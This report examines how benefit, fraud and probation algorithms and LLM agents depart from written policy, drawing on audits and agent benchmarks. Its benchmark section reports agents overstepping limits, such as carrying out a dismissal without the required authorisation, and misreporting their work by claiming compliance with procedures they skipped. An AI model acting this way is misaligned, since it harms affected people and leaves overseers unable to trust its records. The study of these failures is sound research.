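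Repairs can also introduce new faults. If one repair in five does so, and repairing the new faults carries the same risk, clearing 100 faults takes about 125 repairs. If one in two does, it takes 200. The proportion for the Australian system is unknown, but there was good reason to fear it was high. Business rules were scattered across several layers of the code, and automated tests of individual components covered less than half of the code in some of the parts that mattered most to compliance decisions.

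Lost documentation raises the risk at every stage, because people who do not know why a line of code exists cannot judge whether an amendment affects it or remove it safely. One official told Deloitte, "we don't know our starting point to make improvements". Deloitte also found senior officials who did not know, as late as May 2025, that the system did not follow the formal policy on human involvement, even though the secretary had already acknowledged the problem in public. An internal document identified 41 key decisions, of which a computer program made 30 entirely and had a substantial part in another seven.

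A fault can also do more harm when a system's use changes, even if the law, the code and the documents stay the same. Suppose the city's software gets one renewal in 500 wrong. With 1,000 renewals a year, two people wrongly lose their allowance, and an officer probably corrects each case without asking what caused it. If the city suspends renewals for three years and then processes 100,000 in a few months, the same fault causes 200 people to lose their allowance, while the officers who used to correct such mistakes are overwhelmed.

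The mix of cases matters as much as their number. Deloitte warns that people with complicated circumstances go through parts of the software that have been tested less. If the city opened its allowance to the self-employed, a routine for irregular incomes that had handled a dozen cases a year might have to handle thousands. The average error rate would rise even though no rule had become less accurate.

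The number of faults in a system depends on how often new ones appear and how long they last. If the city's software acquires two new faults a year and each lasts three years on average, it will eventually contain about six at any time. Finding faults twice as fast, or introducing half as many, would reduce that to three. In the Australian software, the fault introduced by the repair lasted about six months before the department found it through regular checks. The 2018 fault, which involved early entry to the Penalty Zone, lasted nearly six years, and staff found it only when they compared the business rules with what the software did.

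## Why do models trained on past cases depart from written policy?

When a hand-coded system such as Australia's compliance software goes wrong, an examiner can look for the faulty rule. A trained model contains no rule that anyone took from the policy. Its developers choose a recorded outcome for it to predict, called the target, and a computer adjusts the model until its predictions fit that outcome as closely as possible in past cases. Formally, the computer searches for the function f that minimizes the sum of L(f(x_i), y_i), where x_i is the facts of past case i, y_i is its recorded outcome, and L measures the gap between prediction and record.

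That sum does not include P(x), the set of decisions that policy allows. The model's decisions therefore match policy only as far as the recorded outcomes do, and only for the kinds of case in the records.

### Old decisions, old policy

The simplest training target is officials' past decisions. Suppose the city replaces its hand-coded rules with a model trained on six years of officers' decisions. The regulations counted rent rebates as income for the first four years, and then the council excluded them. The records include 600 claimants who were over the income limit only if their rebates counted. Officers refused 400 of them under the old rule and paid 200 under the new one, so every officer followed the policy in force at the time. But if the model is trained without dates, its data will show only that two-thirds of such claims were refused. It may then refuse all of them, although P(x)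 is now {grant}.

The usual test would not reveal the problem. Developers check a model against past decisions that they held back from training. If rebates are rare, this model might agree with 98 per cent of those decisions, but that figure measures agreement with past practice rather than with the current rule. The city could drop the records from before the rule changed, if somebody remembers the change. Officers' mistakes and shortcuts enter the model in the same way, but they did not stop on a particular date, so dropping older records would not remove them all.

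### What Rotterdam trained its model to find

Many agencies use trained models to choose whom to investigate and leave decisions about benefits to staff. Rotterdam did this from 2017 to 2021, using a model built by the consulting firm Accenture to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data and describe them in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023). The model calculated each person's score by running 315 facts about them through 500 decision trees, each a branching series of yes/no questions.

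The model's training label was whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules. This was a poor proxy for fraud because an honest mistake on a form got the same label as deliberate cheating. Rotterdam said many breaches happened because recipients had to report small changes immediately, through a process that many did not understand. Someone who reads Dutch badly is more likely to get such a form wrong, so a model trained on this label can treat poor Dutch as a sign of fraud. People who had not met the city's language requirement were almost twice as likely to be rated high risk as people who had.

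Some of the inputs were proxies too. Caseworkers could write general comments in a person's file, but the model's input was only whether there was a comment. A comment that someone showed a desire to achieve results had the same effect on the score as a comment that they showed none.

The way the training cases were selected caused another problem. They covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, some at random, some after anonymous tips and some in checks on a whole category, such as all the men in one postcode. In a made-up example, men and women break the rules equally often, in 5 cases out of 100. The city investigates 100 men at random and finds 5 breaches. It investigates 100 women after tips from neighbours, who are often right, and finds 40. A model trained on these 200 cases will rate women as eight times as risky as men.

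Nobody outside the city government can tell how far this happened in Rotterdam, because officials would not explain in detail how they had chosen the cases. But the training data clearly included too few young people. It had 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Even so, youth raised scores more than any other factor in the journalists' tests.

Showing that this model departed from official policy is harder than showing that it was bad. Dutch law forbids discrimination by gender or ethnic background but gives officials wide latitude when they look for welfare fraud, and in 2023 the courts were still considering the limits of that latitude. The clearest standard was the city's own test for discrimination, included in the code, which checked whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, neighbourhood or relationship status more often than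 others. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city never ran that test but ran similar ones, found that some groups were over-represented, removed some of the proxies and kept using the model. In 2021, the year the city suspended the model, a city councillor still insisted that it had no bias.

Unequal rates would be easier to defend if the flagged groups broke the rules more often, but Rotterdam declined to release the figures needed to check this.

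### A cut-off that follows the staffing

These models produce scores, and somebody has to decide which scores lead to action. Policy may state a level of risk at which to act, but in practice the number of staff often determines the cut-off.

Suppose the city's policy is to review every allowance claim with at least a 20 per cent risk of overpayment and to leave the rest alone. A model scores 10,000 claims, and 700 of them reach 20 per cent. In March the office has enough officers for 500 reviews, so it reviews the 500 claims with the highest scores. In April it borrows staff and reviews 1,000. Assume the claims and scores are the same in both months.

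| | March: 500 reviews | April: 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that policy says to review | 700 | 700 |
| Required reviews that do not happen | 200 | 0 |
| Reviews of claims below 20 per cent | 0 | 300 |
| Claimant in 600th place, risk 22 per cent | Passed | Reviewed |
| Claimant in 900th place, risk 15 per cent | Passed | Reviewed |

The system passes the claimant in 600th place in March and sends her for review in April, although her circumstances, the policy and the model have not changed. The policy required a review, so the system departed from it in March. It also departed from policy in April, when the claimant in 900th place was sent for review and an officer asked for his bank statements without any basis in the policy. The decision S(x) should depend only on the facts of the case, but here it also depends on how many officers are at work and on everyone else's scores. If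 200 riskier claims arrive, someone in 450th place falls to 650th and is not reviewed in a month when officers can review only 500 claims.

A staff shortage is an understandable reason for the 200 missing reviews, but it can't explain the 300 extra ones. The city could avoid both problems by changing its policy to "review as many of the highest-scoring claims as staff allow", but it would then have to give up the promise that people with the same risk are treated the same.

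Rotterdam ranked its 30,000 recipients by risk and treated roughly the top tenth, those ranked above 27,000, as high risk. The journalists took a typical 30-year-old man, ranked 16,815th, and changed his details one at a time.

| Change | Places moved | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
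| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The woman at the end of this list is above the cutoff. If the city had only enough staff to review 1,000 people, the cutoff would have been 29,000 and she would have been below it.

### Amsterdam tries to correct the model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it designed its own model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using documents, data and several versions of the model that the city released to journalists. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can read. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

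The city also set standards in advance. Smart Check was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, find errors in a larger share of those it flagged, and distribute the burden of wrongful investigations equally across groups. The city committed publicly to equal treatment by listing it among the pilot's advantages in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants from non-Western countries as Western nationals, even though it did not use nationality as an input. The team then gave less weight to past cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had made a serious error, and more weight to similar cases involving Western nationals. After that, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and internal tests showed a 20 per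 cent gain in accuracy.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while staff reviewed the same files, and the model missed each of the standards the city had set. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias correction had worked on old investigations, but among new applicants the bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged.

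Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing a model for nationality does not balance it for women of a particular nationality, or for those women in a particular district. Each smaller group is also harder to test. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on development.

### A Swedish formula in Dutch probation

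The Dutch probation service advises courts on suspects and offenders. From 2018, its staff had to use a tool called OxRec in every advisory case. OxRec uses 13 facts about a person to calculate the chance that they will reoffend within two years. Staff used it about 43,500 times a year. In February 2026 the Dutch government published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an inspection report by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid. The report concludes that the tool had not made a correct prediction since its launch.

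Coding errors were part of the reason. The developers at Oxford University had written one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the probation service's software swapped them. It also used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the published 0.571. Finally, it wrongly classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, but this happened to do no harm because the swap meant they still got the prisoners' formula.

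The rest came from the training data. OxRec's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service applied them to suspects and to people who had never been in prison. It also defined 11 of the 13 facts differently. In Sweden, having a job meant paid work for at least four hours a month, whereas the Dutch service also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. When a validation study found the scores too high for Dutch clients, the developers lowered everyone's score in the same way. That can correct the average, but the Swedish weights still determine who ranks above whom.

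The service removed two of the original inputs without retraining the model. It left out migration background because the Dutch constitution forbids distinctions by ethnicity. Instead, it gave every client 30.75 per cent of the extra risk that the formula attaches to a migration background, which was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. The second input was severe mental illness. The software scored every client as having none, so people with psychoses got scores that were too low.

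Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid estimated the combined effect by simulating the possible combinations of inputs.

| Risk category from the faulty tool | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are shares of simulated cases, and some combinations of facts are much more common among real clients than others. The inspectors did not examine how often a wrong category changed the advice to a court. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), nobody can now reconstruct how often that happened, because staff combined the score with their own judgement.

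The service also departed from policy in its procedure, because it had not assessed OxRec's privacy risks, as European data protection law requires for a tool that profiles people. The tool also used income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use such proxies only under strict conditions, including evidence that they substantially improve the predictions, which the service did not have. After a law professor raised the issue in 2020, the service replied that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. The inspectors cited this reply against the service, since an input with so little effect is unlikely to improve the predictions substantially.

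The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. It plans to bring the tool back after making all the improvements. The government accepts that the tool had faults, but it wants further research into whether the two inputs amount to discrimination.

### Fairness tests at the UK welfare department

In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model on its reviews of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model helps select claims for review, and staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the reviews have expanded rapidly since 2022 and will reach millions of people.

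A month earlier the department had told a member of parliament that it did not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if a review is not a fraud investigation. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews check whether people get the correct amount, and that a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud. It therefore matters what the model is trained to predict. A model trained only to predict overpayments would miss people who are paid too little, although the reviews are meant for them too. There is no evidence so far that the model departs from policy.

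The department has published more about an older model, which screens requests for advances, payments that new claimants can get before their first regular one. The department trained it on past fraudulent requests, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. An internal analysis from February 2024, reported in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, found significant disparities for every characteristic it examined. A fuller assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. Under its standard, the model should refer a group more often only if its referrals in that group are also more often correct. A referral counts as correct if an official then refuses the advance.

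The middle columns below come from that assessment. The last column is their product, the number of refused requests the model found per request it scored, relative to the comparison group.

| Group (compared with) | Referred | Correct when referred | Refusals per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
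| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The department acknowledged that the model fell short for people over 45. Requests from people aged 55 to 65 produced more refusals than those from the comparison group, but not nearly enough to justify 2.8 times as many referrals. The department said it would retrain the model, but it saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, partly because a flag typically delays a legitimate request by only one day.

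The department judged the result for couples good because both figures are below 1. This test is lenient, since couples produced only a fifth as many refusals per request as single people but the model referred them 83 per cent as often. Its referrals of couples were therefore far more likely to be mistaken than its referrals of single people.

Whether the model treated non-UK nationals fairly depends on the standard of fairness. Its referrals were about as accurate for them as for UK nationals, which suggests that it did not treat them more harshly on the same evidence. But if they are referred more than twice as often with the same accuracy, they are also wrongly referred more than twice as often. The model would therefore fail Amsterdam's standard, which required an equal burden of wrongful investigations. In August 2026 a citizens' rights watchdog closed its inquiry without further action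 after the department assured it that nationality was not a risk factor, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The first version of Amsterdam's model shows the limits of that assurance, because it did not use nationality as an input either.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could not test its model for discrimination by race or sex because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. Amnesty International, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, objects that the department may have built systems nobody can test for discrimination.

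### People depart from policy too

Supporters of these models argue that officials who choose cases by hand also depart from policy, and that nobody measures how often. Amsterdam did, and found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the same groups that Smart Check wrongly flagged in the pilot. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong. When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found that hard to accept. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

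This is a good argument for testing caseworkers by the same standards, but it offers little support for Smart Check, which was no more accurate than the caseworkers and flagged more people.

There is stronger evidence that the British model is useful. DWP calculates that it finds fraudulent requests 2.9 times as efficiently as random selection. If 10% of requests were fraudulent, officials choosing at random would have to check 1,000 to find 100 frauds, and 900 honest people would wait. With the model, they would check about 345, and 245 honest people would wait. But the model concentrates checks on older people and non-UK nationals, whereas random selection would spread them evenly. The department did not compare the model with officials' own selections, so the figure does not show that the model is better than officials at choosing which requests to check.

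A Dutch probation service training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. On the measure that Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid uses, a coin scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. OxRec scored 0.75 on the Swedish prisoners and 0.68 in the Dutch validation study. But the Dutch study tested the formula as its developers intended, while staff were using the version with the formulas swapped.

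## How well do language models follow written policy?

Rotterdam's fraud model learned from old cases and never had the city's rules as an input. An organisation can give a language model the policy itself, as text, and connect the model to software tools that look up and change records. The model then works as an agent that talks to a customer or claimant, decides what to look up and acts on what it finds.

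Researchers mostly test agents in simulated companies. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline and an online shop, each with a database, a set of tools and a short written policy. A second language model plays the customer. In one task the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and booking again. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

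Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass this check and still break the policy, for instance by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. The database looks the same either way, so the score can miss violations of procedure even though it detects outcomes that violate the policy.

### Four ways to get a case wrong

If the city replaced its allowance software with a language model and gave it the regulations and the staff manual, the model could fail a claimant in any of these ways.

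| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a clause | The regulations exclude rent rebates from income, but the model counts one | A separate check of the calculation |
| Omitting a step | A claimant reports hardship, and the model refuses her without sending the case to an officer | Software that blocks the refusal until an officer has seen it |
| Lacking a fact | The claimant reported hardship to the housing office, whose records the model cannot open | Access to those records |
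| Following flawed text literally | The manual gives eviction and illness as examples of hardship, and the model treats the list as complete | A clearer manual |

The same refusal letter can result when a model ignores a clause, skips a step, lacks access to a record, or follows a badly drafted list. A more capable model should ignore fewer clauses and skip fewer steps, but it still can't read a record that the city hasn't connected to it. A model that follows the manual more closely may also apply a badly drafted list more strictly.

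### Success on every run

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same case can end differently from one run to the next. To measure this consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With three successes in four runs, the estimate is 0.75 for pass^1, 3/6 or 0.5 for pass^2, and zero for pass^4.

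Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^4, the chance of succeeding at a task in all four attempts. Agent A has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, independently each time, so its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Agent B always succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^4 is 0.80.

| | pass^1 | pass^4 | Chance that two identical claims get one right and one wrong result |
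|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.41 | 32% |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |

Agent A would treat two neighbours with identical claims differently about a third of the time, for no reason anyone could give. Agent B treats identical claims the same way, but it fails everyone in certain situations, as faulty code does. Real models fall between the two. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of single runs in the shop, and its pass^8 was about 0.25. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 0.02, which means that many of its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

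### Losing track of a long handbook

Real policies are longer than τ-bench's. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks in finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics and human resources. Each task had its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages and a short, ordinary request, such as dealing with the day's emails. Programs checked about 13 requirements per task, more than a quarter of which were prohibitions. A run passed only if it met every requirement.

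In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2 per cent of runs, and most of the leading models passed fewer than 25 per cent. Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have since tied at 52.3 per cent, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark page. This is rapid progress, but some of it could come from training on the tasks, which are public.

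The strict standard, which fails a run for a single missed requirement, makes these agents look less competent than they are. An agent with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 13 requirements would pass 51 per cent of runs. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed requirement per run, the leading models' scores roughly doubled. But the missed requirement was often to get approval or to stop, and these are the kinds of rules an organisation most needs an agent to follow.

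In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out the whole dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead.

Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a finance task. The handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000, but the approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. The model had retrieved every fact it needed, including who posted the approval, but while reasoning it confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the item. More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes, since higher effort settings raised some models' scores, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered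 another's.

Other agents skipped the check altogether. A pharmacy's handbook required staff to stop if a patient's laboratory results were more than six months old. The date in one file's name showed that the patient's results were a day too old. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

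In nearly every failed run, the agent confidently reported that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken. If the city let its model write the records that examiners check for procedural departures, a file could describe a hardship assessment that never took place. A log kept by the surrounding software is better evidence because it shows which files the agent opened.

### Facts the model cannot see

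An agent can also break a policy because it lacks a fact that the organisation holds. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which an employee asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and personnel staff may see. Nothing in the file's name or the folder indicates the restriction, so the agent shares the file.

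This is still a departure from official policy, because the company knew the file was restricted even though its agent did not.

Wu and Gong built a test called PhantomPolicy from 60 risky requests of this kind and 60 harmless ones. They ran it twice with five models, first without policy text and then with general rules in the instructions. In both versions, the agents could not see which files or people the rules applied to.

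| Model | Violations in 60 risky requests, no policy text | With general rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |

The violation rates in the first column, 90 to 98 per cent, are weak evidence of how well models follow policy, because the models had no policy to follow. Their instructions also told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. The second column, which shows the effect of general rules, is better evidence. Violations fell to 40.7 per cent overall because the larger models more often declined or held back when a request might be risky, while the smallest model barely changed.

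The surrounding software can supply the missing fact, which better instructions can't do. Wu and Gong also wrote a program that works out what each action would do to the company's records and blocks the action if the result would break a rule. It classified 93 per cent of the runs correctly, against 69 per cent for a filter that only looked for sensitive content such as pay figures. The program had complete records, though, because the researchers had created them for the test. A city whose housing office and benefits office keep separate files would have to connect those files before using such a program.

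### When the written policy is wrong

An agent may follow a written policy exactly and still not do what the organisation wants. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) call this "compliant but wrong" behaviour in *PolicyBank*. They looked for τ-bench tasks whose official answer contradicted the written policy, and treated that answer as what the company had meant.

| Gap in the policy | Written policy | What the company "really" wanted |
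|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Insurance pays for cancellations for health or weather reasons | It also pays for other unforeseen reasons |
| Missing exception | Customers may exchange an item for a different version of it | A customer whose chair arrives broken may have the same version |
| False condition | Customers who complain of a delay and want to change or cancel may get compensation | They may get it without changing or cancelling |

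Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1 per cent of the time on new airline tasks with the same gaps. Choi and colleagues then added PolicyBank, a set of notes on how to apply each rule, and success rose to 74 per cent. A second model revises the notes whenever a developer explains a mistake. When the developer reported only that a run had failed, the success rate was 31 per cent. Clarifications written by hand produced the highest rate, 90 per cent.

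The score of 1 per cent is not as bad as it looks, because these gaps began as errors in the test's answers, which other researchers have since corrected to match the policy. Gemini was mostly doing what the text required. A public agency would usually want that, because its written rules bind it even when officials wish they had drafted them differently. If the city's model learned from a developer's comments to pay claimants whom the regulations exclude, its notes would amount to an unpublished policy, like the one in *Lumba*. Following the text literally is a departure from policy only where the text given to the model conflicts with a higher layer of policy.

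PolicyBank's notes are at least readable, so officials could use them to find badly drafted rules and then amend the published text.

### Checkers that run alongside the agent

Since instructions alone are unreliable, some researchers add a second program that checks the agent while it works. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses another language model as the checker. Before the agent changes any record, the checker reads the conversation and the policy, then either allows the change or blocks it and explains what is missing, such as the customer's consent. On 50 airline tasks, the share completed correctly in all four attempts (pass^4) rose from 0.46 to 0.58 with GPT 5.4, from 0.72 to 0.78 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.48 to 0.60 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

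The improvement came mainly from refusals. With the checker, all three models refused correctly on every run of the 24 tasks that required a refusal. On the 26 tasks that required a change, two of the three did no better than without the checker.

A policy checker needs access to the conversation because many rules concern what people have said to each other. Kang and colleagues compared their checker, PolicyGuard, with ToolGuard, which uses ordinary code and receives only the details of the proposed change. ToolGuard helped GPT 5.4 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 from 0.72 to 0.58 because it blocked legitimate changes. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard, it blocked every legitimate change.

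PolicyGuard acts only when the agent is about to change a record, and by then it may already have skipped a step. The same team's later system, described in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), tracks the whole procedure. A model first turns each policy into a flowchart. After every customer message, a checker identifies how far the case has progressed and gives the agent its next step. The table gives pass^4 for GPT 5.4.

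| Simulated company | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Shop | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telephone company | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Nearly all of PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard comes from the telephone company, whose policy requires long sequences of diagnosis, instruction and checking. The differences in the shop are not statistically significant. Giving the agent the flowchart without a separate checker did not make it better at completing permitted changes in any of the three companies.

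The team also checked 160 runs at the telephone company for the required steps and their order. Among runs that reached the right result, only 35 per cent had followed the whole procedure without a checker, compared with 63 per cent with PolicyGuide. The usual score counts the rest as successes even though they departed from the procedure. Across all 160 runs, the share with both the right result and the right procedure rose from 17.5 to 56.2 per cent. PolicyGuide's developers wrote the list of steps themselves, though two of them first drafted it independently, using the policy and the support manual.

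Even so, more than four runs in ten still failed. PolicyGuide is also only advisory, because an agent can get a blocked change through by immediately repeating it. If a rule has a clear answer, an agency could instead have a model translate it into code once and then use ordinary software to apply it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses this approach to check the reasons given in notices that end food aid.

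GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better without help. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Choi and colleagues left out the telephone company because the best agents already passed about 98 per cent of its tasks, whereas GPT 5.4 without a checker passed 38 per cent of single runs in Kang's experiment. An agency can't rely on a score from a public ranking unless it runs the model in a similar way.

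### Two chatbots and the people who relied on them

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, also gave other wrong answers about the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), tests in 2024 found that it failed to give the correct minimum wage, told shops they could refuse cash although a 2020 city law forbids it, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The chatbot did not decide cases, but a landlord who followed its advice could have broken the law.

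Mayor Eric Adams admitted the chatbot had problems but kept it online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city added a warning not to use the answers "as legal or professional advice". This left business owners to check the law themselves, although the chatbot was meant to do that for them. The chatbot's foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end the chatbot, and VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* reports that he did.

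A Canadian tribunal has ruled on who is responsible for such a mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares but did not grant them after booking. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot told customers who had already travelled that they could apply within 90 days, and linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt did not open the page, bought a ticket and later asked for the difference, about $880.

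Air Canada refused. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to the tribunal's summary reported in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability*. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. According to Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024), the tribunal found that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

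Air Canada lost the case even though the correct policy was one click away. The case is weaker evidence about language models, because the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT was released, and the airline's chatbot may have used older technology.

### From customer service to public decisions

Published audits of language models in real benefit decisions appear to be rare, and the same may be true of immigration, so the nearest evidence comes from related work. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested models on the files of a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could trace themes through a family's case notes but could not correctly identify the notes relevant to the agency's goals for the family, especially in complex cases. A model deciding benefit claims from a file would have to do similar sorting, and any relevant note it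 missed would leave a fact out of the decision.

Simulated customer service leaves out much of what makes public decisions difficult. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy allowed only one outcome, which makes scoring simple. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can exercise discretion over something like the city's hardship waiver.

Simulated customers also differ from real claimants. They start with written instructions about what to ask for, whereas a real claimant may not know that an eviction notice matters and so never mention it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that people who need benefits depend most on correct decisions and are the least equipped to challenge wrong ones. Real claimants also describe the same facts in different ways, which repeated runs of one task hardly test. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*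 (2025) uses 100 questions about benefit eligibility to test whether a model's answer depends on who the user seems to be. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrites each of a set of complaints about companies in 36 versions and uses other models to check that the facts have not changed.

Some of the tests are also faulty. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine tests of rule-based decisions, not including τ-bench or HANDBOOK.md. One scoring program deleted decimal points, turning a correct tax answer of $259,487.13 into nearly $26 million. Fixing this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. Another test asked the agent to tell managers whether their budgets were sufficient, but gave full marks to replies that got this backwards as long as the totals were right. Errors like these can make a model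 look much worse or somewhat better than it is.

The simulations may also be harder than ordinary office work. Panavas and colleagues gave their agents out-of-date files and irrelevant messages to deal with, while many benefit claims are routine. An agency could also limit the model to recommending decisions. The failure rate of nearly half on HANDBOOK.md therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often a benefits office would make mistakes. The kinds of failure are more likely than the rate to be similar, because an agent that disregards a missing approval in a personnel office could just as easily disregard a hardship claim. To estimate its own failure rate, the city would have to run each of its past claims through the model several times and check the steps as well as the results.

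## Do human reviewers keep decisions within policy?

An agency that does not trust its software to decide cases can have it recommend decisions and leave the final decision to an official. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes such oversight as a central part of efforts around the world to regulate government algorithms. It assumes that a person who can reject the system's output will catch its departures from policy.

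Suppose the city's software still counts rent rebates as income, but an officer must now approve each refusal. A claimant earns 1,400 and has a rebate of 200. If the screen shows only "income 1,600, limit 1,500, refuse", the officer has no reason to object. To catch the error, she needs to see where the 1,600 came from, know that the regulations exclude rebates, and have time to look. Because she reviews only refusals, she will not see claims the software wrongly granted.

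### Few changes in Poland

Polish caseworkers overrode the profiling software in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 ministry letter that put the early rate at only 0.58 per cent. Yet 49.3 per cent of caseworkers had changed a profile at least once, which means many knew how to do it but rarely did.

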